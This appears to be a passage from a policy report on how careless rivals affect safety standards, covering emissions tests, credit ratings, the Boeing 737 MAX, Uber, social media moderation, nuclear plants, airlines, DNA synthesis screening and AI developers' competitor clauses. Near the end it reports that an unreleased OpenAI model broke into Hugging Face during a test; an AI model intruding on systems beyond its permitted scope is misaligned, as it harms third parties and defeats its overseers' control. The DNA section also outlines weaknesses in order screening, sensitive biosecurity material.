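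This is strong evidence that competition encouraged fraud, though Bennett and colleagues stop short of calling it proof of causation, because garages choose where to open. The data also can't show which garage in a neighbourhood became lenient first. Bennett and colleagues write that new garages led the race to the bottom, but their estimates suggest a milder conclusion. They base the claim on the finding that each nearby competitor raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established one's. With no competitors nearby, however, a new garage passed about one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. New garages were therefore more lenient only when they had five or more competitors nearby, and the average garage had 1.6.

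Enforcement didn't end the practice. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Fewer than 1% of all garages, honest and dishonest, permanently lost their licences that year. Bennett and colleagues estimate that there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests over the four years if no garage had had a competitor within 0.2 miles.

Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that combined emissions data gathered outside the laboratory with measures of how many close substitutes buyers had. The researchers found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

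### Credit ratings when a third agency grew

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade and wants it to be high, but investors, who use it for free, need it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business for decades. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

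Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how S&P and Moody's reacted to competition from Fitch, which grew faster in some industries than in others. They compared the two agencies' ratings across industries and years from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, about one firm in five was rated one step higher than it would otherwise have been, for instance A instead of A−. When they followed the same firms over time, the effect shrank to one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

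The ratings also became less informative, so investors could not correct for the higher grades by simply marking them all down. Where Fitch had a 13% market share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe investments. Where Fitch had a 31% share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These multiples are imprecise because they are based on fewer than 200 defaults. The link between ratings and the interest that investors demanded also weakened by about a third.

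To check whether Fitch had simply grown fastest where ratings were rising anyway, Becker and Milbourn predicted its growth from its 1995 market share alone, since it had more room to expand where it started small. The estimated effect on ratings became larger, though they advise against reading much into its size. Following Klein and Leffler, they argue that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and that Fitch weakened this incentive by taking some of those profits away.

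Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. Using the same measure of competition, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. So the best-known evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings depends on a statistical choice that specialists still debate.

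It is also unclear whether Fitch loosened first. Becker and Milbourn found that its ratings were a fifth of a step higher than its rivals' for the same bonds. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* is closer to the case of a careless newcomer. It covers new agencies that began rating structured finance, meaning securities built from pools of loans, when the established agencies had extremely poor reputations. The newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies. There is only suggestive evidence that the established agencies also became more generous as the newcomers gained market share.

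Ratings of governments fit this pattern less well. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so the larger agencies didn't automatically copy a lenient rival. The paper also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings for market share.

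In 2011, the rating agency S&P rated six deals for bonds backed by commercial mortgages by a different method from the one it said it was using. Customers punished it, and by the end of the year it had lost its place in that market. It returned in mid-2012 with new criteria that were looser relative to other agencies' standards, and won back some of the business. To promote the criteria, S&P published a study claiming that bonds rated under them could survive another Great Depression. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015) found the study false and misleading, and S&P agreed to retract it without admitting or denying the finding.

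S&P lost customers, which is the penalty the reputation formula relies on. But those customers were bond issuers, who like high ratings, so the easiest way for S&P to regain business was to loosen its standards further. An AI developer that lost cautious buyers after a scandal might also find it easier to replace them with permissive buyers than to win them back.

In January 2015, S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to the SEC and $19 million to two states, and to stay out of one part of the market for a year. The SEC said it would not tolerate such "race to the bottom" behaviour. S&P and Moody's also reached large settlements with the Justice Department over inflated mortgage ratings that had contributed to the financial crisis, and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings.

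Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested whether those promises made any difference. They studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls, so a downgrade costs the agency's own client a median of about $520,000 a year. A typical increase in that cost (one standard deviation) made agencies 26% less likely to downgrade the client in any given quarter. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that it weakened after the settlements.

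Banks that made these loans knew enough to charge more interest when the agency's conflict was greater. They also passed on part of the problem by selling such loans more often and sooner to investors, who tend to know less and who demanded much less extra interest for the risk than the banks had.

Garages and rating agencies are also relevant to AI as inspectors. If a developer could choose and pay the company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, testers would compete to please developers, as garages compete to please drivers. This would make outside testing a weaker check than it looks.

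### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular airliner. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in August 2011 it instead launched the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design that it could deliver sooner. Airbus had a better product and hadn't loosened its safety standards, so the MAX is evidence about commercial pressure in general and only indirectly about careless rivals.

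The fullest account of the competitive pressure on Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They relied on internal documents and interviews, which can show what people were worried about but can't measure how much competition with Airbus contributed. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five factors the committee blamed. Only production pressure comes directly from competition with Airbus. The other four are faulty assumptions about design and performance, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

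Pilot training is the clearest link between that race and the crashes. Airlines that already flew the 737 did not want to send their pilots to a simulator for the new model, because simulator training is expensive and takes pilots off the schedule. Boeing made avoiding this training a selling point, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing later asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Many pilots therefore didn't know the software existed.

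MCAS also relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

Cost and schedule affected other decisions. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained to the company in 2019 that managers had rejected a backup method of calculating airspeed because of its cost and possible effect on training. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms to remind staff of deadlines, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged Boeing to stop the production line because tired employees were making mistakes, but Boeing kept it running. Investigators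 did not trace the crashes to production errors, so Pierson's warning is better evidence that employees were under pressure than that the pressure contributed to the crashes.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA left the 737 MAX in service, and in March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. In January 2020 Boeing recommended the simulator training it had worked hard to avoid.

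There is no sign that Airbus or anyone else copied Boeing's shortcuts. The committee's staff also discuss how mergers had changed Boeing's culture, so the company might have taken those shortcuts even without competition from the A320neo. But the training promise is hard to explain unless the airlines could have turned to a rival. The airlines buying the plane also wanted the feature that made it harder to tell pilots about the danger.

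### Uber's self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone and turned back to the road about one second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

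Uber had removed some existing protections. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, while General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which it said was incompatible with its own system (Streetsblog, 2019). Uber's software waited one second before braking hard for a sudden danger, because false alarms had been a problem. An AI developer makes a similar tradeoff when it loosens a filter to stop it annoying honest users.

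Competition is a plausible motive for Uber's decision to cut the second operator, but the NTSB didn't establish it. Uber was far behind Waymo, Google's sister company. In March 2018 it was struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. The two companies counted interventions differently, but the gap is still very large. A company that far behind has more reason to take risks than the leader does, though it can also cut an operator just to save a salary.

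So no rival relaxed its safety standards first. If anything, Uber was the careless competitor, and the other companies didn't follow its example. After the crash, Toyota and Nvidia paused their own road tests. Uber also stopped testing and rebuilt its system. It told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for her death, and they later charged the operator. Uber sold the self-driving unit at the end of 2020.

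The evidence is good on what Uber did but poor on why. Unlike in the other cases, the penalty came within months. A fatal autonomous car crash leaves a wreck, a recording and an identifiable company, which most AI misuse does not.

### Social media after Twitter's cuts

Twitter's cuts more closely resemble the arrival of an unrestrained AI rival, because the company made them openly and competitors could watch what happened. Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and a week later dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. He said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

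Trust-and-safety teams write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, fraud and dangerous content. At first they lost less than other departments. Yoel Roth, who ran them, put the initial cut at about 15%. Figures the company later gave Australia's online safety regulator show that by the end of May 2023 its trust-and-safety workforce, including contractors, had shrunk by 30%, from 4,062 people to 2,849. The number of safety engineers, who maintain the systems that find harmful posts for moderators to remove, had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55.

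Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also cut jobs, including those of people who worked on safety. Meta announced 11,000 job losses on 9 November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had hired too many people because he expected the pandemic's boom in online activity to last. Alphabet gave a similar reason for cutting 12,000 jobs in January 2023. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse and disinformation, reportedly lost about a third of its staff. Meta didn't publish how many safety jobs it cut, and continued to say, as it had in 2021, that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security.

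The simplest explanation is that the whole technology sector was cutting staff. Technology companies laid off more than 400,000 people in 2022 and 2023, many of them at firms that had no content to moderate. Interest rates were rising and the advertising market was weak. Meta announced its first cuts five days after Twitter's, which is too soon for it to have planned cuts of that size in response.

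If Twitter's example had made it easier to cut safety in particular, safety teams elsewhere should have shrunk faster than other departments. Meta and Google haven't published the numbers needed to check this. Twitter seems to have cut a smaller share of its safety staff than of its whole workforce, which Musk said fell from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 by April 2023. The comparison is rough because the regulator's figures include contractors and Musk's apparently don't.

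Zuckerberg's later statements and actions are better evidence of imitation. In a June 2023 podcast interview, he said that Musk's cuts had probably been good for the industry because other managers had wanted to make similar changes but had been shy about it, though he was talking about layers of management, not moderators. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users, a system it openly borrowed from X (formerly Twitter). It also stopped using automated filters to look for less serious violations. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff", but said it would take down fewer innocent people's posts by mistake.

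X loosened its moderation first, and Meta, a larger company, followed and named X as its model. But Zuckerberg also called the recent American election a cultural turning point, and Meta had political reasons to please the incoming administration. Nobody has separated X's influence from the election's. Meta also wasn't losing users to X over Meta's moderation, so X's example may have mattered mainly as proof that a large platform could loosen its rules and survive.

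In July 2023 Musk said that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Many advertisers didn't want their brands to appear beside hateful posts, so they watched X more closely than most customers would and left quickly. Yet a year and a half later Meta adopted part of X's approach to moderation. Meta had less to fear from a boycott because it has millions of advertisers, many of them small businesses with few alternatives.

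### Outsiders, willing buyers and late penalties

The cases differ in how much a rival contributed to the fall in standards. They are more alike in who was harmed, what the customer wanted and when the penalty came.

| Case | Who was harmed | What the paying customer wanted | When the penalty came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People breathing the air | A pass | Rarely |
| Credit ratings | Investors relying on the rating | A high rating | Years later, in settlements |
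| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | An efficient aircraft without new simulator training | More than seven years after launch |
| Uber | A pedestrian | There was hardly a customer yet | Within months of removing the second operator |
| Social media | Users and the people they target | An audience, without embarrassing posts nearby | Within months from advertisers |

In every case, most or all of the harm fell on people who hadn't bought anything from the company that cut corners. Airline passengers come closest to being customers, but they choose flights by price and schedule. Few could have told a MAX from an older 737, let alone known about MCAS.

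Customers of the garages and rating agencies wanted lower standards, which is worse for safety than having customers who can't judge it. Better information helps buyers who would prefer a safe product if they could recognise one, but a driver with a polluting car already knows which garage is lenient and goes there for that reason. Someone who wants an AI model to help with an attack likewise knows which model is lenient and chooses it for that reason.

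Late penalties matter because managers who cut corners collect the savings first. Boeing sold thousands of MAX aircraft before the first crash, and a credit rating may take ten years or more to prove wrong. But standards can fall even when consequences come quickly, as happened at X and Uber. X's owner was willing to lose the money, and Uber probably didn't expect an accident.

Competition seems to have had the opposite effect on stock analysts, whom Becker and Milbourn mention. Analysts forecast companies' results, and other researchers have found that their work improves when more of them cover the same company. The investors who use the forecasts pay the analysts indirectly, and a forecast of next quarter's earnings proves right or wrong within months. Buyers can check an AI model's reliability about as quickly, but not its resistance to misuse.

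## In which industries did safety hold despite careless rivals?

American nuclear plants and airlines became safer in the 1980s, although some of their owners were careless or short of money. Some companies that make DNA to order have screened orders for dangerous sequences since 2009 at their own expense, although some competitors don't. The chemical industry also adopted a safety code in the 1980s, but the companies that signed it cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't.

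### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident also cost the owners of other plants money, though they had done nothing to cause it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing new licences for a time and ordered changes at plants across the country, and many Americans turned against nuclear power. If the damage from an accident exceeded the plant owner's insurance, federal law also required the owners of all other reactors to help pay, then up to $5 million per reactor. Each company therefore had a direct financial interest in how well the worst operator ran its plant.

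Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this situation. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, the book describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling. Rees credits much of the later improvement to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which nuclear plant owners set up within a year of the accident.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to every plant, usually about every two years. The teams include engineers from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They watch the operators at work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. In the 1980s INPO's president read out the grades to the assembled chief executives at a closed meeting, so those with the worst plants had to face colleagues who might end up paying for their mistakes. The owners' mutual insurer also required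 INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums.

Embarrassment and higher premiums weren't always enough. INPO privately criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO then wrote to the company's directors, and the chief executive soon left. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom only after the regulator had cut off the plant's income.

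It is hard to say how much of the wider improvement came from INPO, because the NRC was changing its rules at the same time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with a large part in making the industry relatively safe. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputes that the NRC had improved much, and points out that some safety issues the NRC had marked as high priority stayed unresolved for nearly 20 years.

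Unlike AI developers, most of the owners were local monopolies, and state regulators let them charge customers for reasonable safety costs. A careless owner in Pennsylvania couldn't take a careful owner's customers in Illinois by selling cheaper electricity. So nuclear power shows that companies can hold one another to a standard when a disaster would hurt them all, but it offers little evidence about whether they could do so while competing for the same buyers.

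### Airlines after deregulation

Airlines competed for the same buyers, but mainly on service until 1978, because the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares. Rose, an economist, describes the worry that airlines' good safety record depended on this protection from price competition. Congress then opened the market to new airlines and lower fares, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept enforcing its safety rules.

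*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accident rates fell substantially over the period, and Rose found no increase in risk after 1978. But airlines that earned less in one year tended to have more accidents the next. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was about 7% lower, for example 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own past, so it wasn't simply that good managers are good at both profit and safety.

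The link held mainly for the smaller airlines in the study. For them, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, compared with about 1% for the whole sample. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be chance, but Rose found a similar pattern in 1981–86 data on incidents, which are dangerous events short of an accident. The difference between small and large airlines in that data was much too big to be chance. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that they can borrow more easily in a bad year.

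A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, found that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their target. Each 10% deviation from the target made an accident 7% less likely. A company just short of its goal may be more tempted to save on maintenance than one with no hope of reaching it. The two studies disagree about airlines in severe financial trouble, but in both, financial pressure affects safety even under strict rules.

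Passengers did little to keep standards up. According to Savage, airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and market failures lead the mainstream ones to offer about the same level of it. The legal minimum mattered more, because a new airline couldn't undercut the others for long by ignoring it. In May 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA grounded the airline only after the crash, in the following month, and investigators also blamed the FAA for supervising ValuJet poorly.

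### DNA made to order

The DNA industry is the closest match to AI, because careful suppliers compete directly with careless ones and no law has required all of them to take precautions. A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier online and receive the DNA by post. Scientists use such orders to develop vaccines and gene therapies, but somebody could also order pieces of a virus and join them together. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to the EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Its members promise to screen both orders and customers. Like AI safeguards against misuse, this screening mostly benefits third parties, and it may delay an honest laboratory's order.

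IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this field, gives the costs of screening DNA orders. Free software can compare an order with known dangerous sequences, so most of the expense is in checking customers. One study found that a check costs $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check adds 7% to 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2%. Orders that the software flags cost more to check. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 for each, though it describes this figure as high.

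The cost of screening is small, but Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, warns that it is fixed, so it becomes a heavier burden as DNA gets cheaper. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) says that some companies skip screening to save money, which gives them an advantage in the market. These companies run little risk of punishment. IFP knows of no bioweapon built from synthetic DNA, and if someone did build one, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to its maker. The value of q in the reputation formula is therefore close to zero.

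The formula therefore predicts that no company would screen, yet the largest ones do. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for a legal mandate, offers one explanation. People in the industry fear that a single scandal, even a near miss, could ruin every company. About four companies control much of the market for bulk orders, so each would bear a large share of the damage.

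The American government has also given suppliers a commercial reason to screen. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that do so. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. These customers rewarded safety, but only because a government had made it a condition of their funding.

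Yassif estimates that consortium members hold about 80% of the world market, leaving roughly one order in five unscreened. An attacker needs only one willing supplier, however small, so market share overstates the protection. There are about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. At the start of 2026, Hovde and colleagues found only one Chinese company that had declared to the American government that it followed the framework, although other Chinese companies belong to the consortium.

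Suppliers that promise to screen orders don't always do it well. With the FBI's approval, a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym and had no connection with influenza research. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that 36 of the 38 sent DNA, enough to make the virus three times over. ACSH, a science advocacy group, reports that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test sent it, and that only one company recognised the danger and asked for proof of safety approval.

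Among the members, 92% shipped the fragments, compared with 96% of the other suppliers. One test with 38 companies can't prove that membership makes no difference, and specialists have disputed the methods of a 2025 study that reached a similar conclusion. But IFP reports that several unpublished tests, one of which its authors worked on, also found screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. The companies have kept paying for screening despite careless competitors, but they have had less reason to pay for screening that works, because customers can't tell a weak check from a strong one until somebody tests it.

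### How much a partial barrier helps

IFP argues that screening DNA orders is still useful when one supplier is careless. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but thieves couldn't tell which, and car theft fell sharply. Likewise, an attacker who doesn't know which DNA suppliers screen risks a police investigation with every order.

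Screening DNA orders works much better when most suppliers do it. Suppose that an attacker picks suppliers at random, that a supplier which screens catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that each blocked order has a 50% chance of ending the attempt, through arrest or discouragement. If 20% of suppliers screen, the attacker still gets the DNA about 90% of the time. That falls to 71% if half of them screen, 44% if 80% do and 18% if they all do. In IFP's more detailed model, screening also brings little benefit at low coverage, but the benefit rises rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP therefore wants at least 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and doubts that voluntary action will achieve this.

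But if the attacker knows of a single supplier that doesn't screen, the attacker is certain to succeed in this example, no matter how many others screen. IFP therefore advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. Commercial incentives conflict with security here, because customers can't reward careful suppliers without knowing which ones they are, and attackers can use the same information to avoid them.

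### The suppliers ask for a law

In June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories. The DNA companies would have little need for a law if their customers already paid for screening. Hovde and colleagues doubt that the companies are trying to burden smaller competitors, because free screening tools keep the cost of complying low.

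On 5 November the White House issued a stricter policy for federally funded DNA buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that from October 2027 they must buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). A federal institute will test the screening instead of relying on the suppliers' word, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory.

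The policy does not cover private buyers, and NTI observes that a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. NTI also notes that, according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip it. A Senate bill from January, which Bergeson and Hutton (2026) summarise in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. A second bill is before the House, and in mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine and pass the two.

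A RAND study, partly funded by Sentinel Bio, estimated the net benefits of different screening policies in the European Union. Voluntary guidance would bring €193 million a year, a condition on research grants about €1.1 billion, and a law covering everyone about €4.6 billion. These sums depend on guesses about how likely a man-made epidemic is, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts. The law's benefits are so much larger because, as in the example above, the last suppliers to start screening close off the easiest route.

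The EU, the United Kingdom and New Zealand are all working on their own screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening even without a treaty, to keep their access to American buyers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, point out that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, are under no mandate. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because scientists can now assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA.

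### A chemical industry code without penalties

Chemical companies also learned that one firm's disaster could hurt them all. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required its members to commit to codes on pollution, plant safety and transport. But in its first decade the programme didn't require outside inspection, and companies that ignored the codes faced no real penalty.

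*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other American chemical companies. Members didn't improve faster, and the estimates suggest that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox argue that without penalties, a careless company can join for the reputation and leave the work to others. They measured pollution, so their result doesn't show whether the programme prevented accidents. The chemical companies had much the same motive as the owners of nuclear reactors, but they lacked inspectors like those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and a regulator ready to close a plant.

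### Which of these conditions AI has

AI developers share blame, though less directly than reactor owners do. After a serious attack, politicians might restrict every developer, including those whose models the attacker never used. But careful companies don't pay for damage done with a competitor's model, so they have less reason to pay for supervising that competitor. Shared blame can also make companies less careful if they can't see or influence what the others do, as Baland and Ferroni's model showed. Reactor owners avoided this problem by inspecting one another.

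The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was useful because it inspected the worst nuclear plants too. AI has some inspection, but it is mostly voluntary, so a developer that doesn't care about safety can decline it.

Governments have only begun to set a legal minimum for AI safety, and enforcing one is harder than in aviation. The FAA could ground ValuJet's whole fleet. A government could order a company to stop hosting a model, but that wouldn't stop people from running copies they had downloaded.

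Few companies can train a frontier model, just as a few dominate the supply of bulk DNA. But a DNA supplier makes every order itself, so it can inspect each one and refuse, while the developer of an open-weight model can't screen how people use it after release. An attacker can also test in private whether the model refuses, with no risk that the developer will report him. The uncertainty that might deter someone from ordering DNA therefore doesn't protect against misuse of an open-weight model.

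Foreign suppliers are the hardest problem. Governments can refuse a foreign airline permission to land or stop a parcel of foreign DNA at the border, but a Chinese open-weight model arrives as a download, which is harder to block. Purchasing rules like those for DNA could keep such models out of federally funded laboratories, and perhaps out of large companies, but they wouldn't stop criminals who want help with an attack, because criminals don't depend on federal funding.

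## What do AI companies' own policies say about less careful rivals?

When governments can't stop a careless rival, careful developers have to decide how to respond. Several have written part of their response into their safety frameworks as competitor clauses, which make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. A company that expected caution to be profitable whatever its rivals did would have little commercial reason to write such a clause, so the clauses publicly show which precautions the companies doubt they could keep up alone.

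### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework tracks a few dangerous abilities, including hacking and help with biological weapons, and sets two levels, High and Critical, at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place. In April 2025 the company added a clause for the case in which another frontier developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that ability, on four conditions:

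- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's does little to limit OpenAI when the rival takes no care at all. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 10%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 15% and still keep the promise. The main limit therefore has to be the judgement about overall risk. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI itself decides how much the rival's model already enables attackers to do.

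Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because it rules out a secret cut and lets staff and customers object at once.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026 because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the same two developments as signs of growing risk, and both involved OpenAI's own models rather than a competitor's carelessness. OpenAI responded by spending more on safety, including on monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing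 cost of the work it covers.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still applied its existing framework and concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards. But OpenAI had reached this level itself, whereas the clause covers cases in which another developer reaches a dangerous level and releases its model without safeguards.

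### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic began with a stricter promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and release. The company retained this promise through several revisions, and version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

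The promise had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was near. A footnote in version 2.2 covered more ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become overall and press the American government to regulate.

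On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its old policy with version 3.0. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on many developers, but the old policy had required Anthropic to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in the July version.

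This explanation omits the footnote, which already let Anthropic respond to a careless rival. In February, the company dropped its default of pausing, which had applied unless it could cite a rival's conduct as a reason not to. It now has to pause only if it can identify conditions that require it.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Its plans include keeping or improving its protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters, vetting for users who need an exemption, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. On paper, these plans hold even if a rival is careless, so in this respect Anthropic's policy is stricter than OpenAI's. The recommendations for the industry go further. For the most advanced models, they include security strong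 enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing the weights, and strong evidence that even malicious employees couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe.

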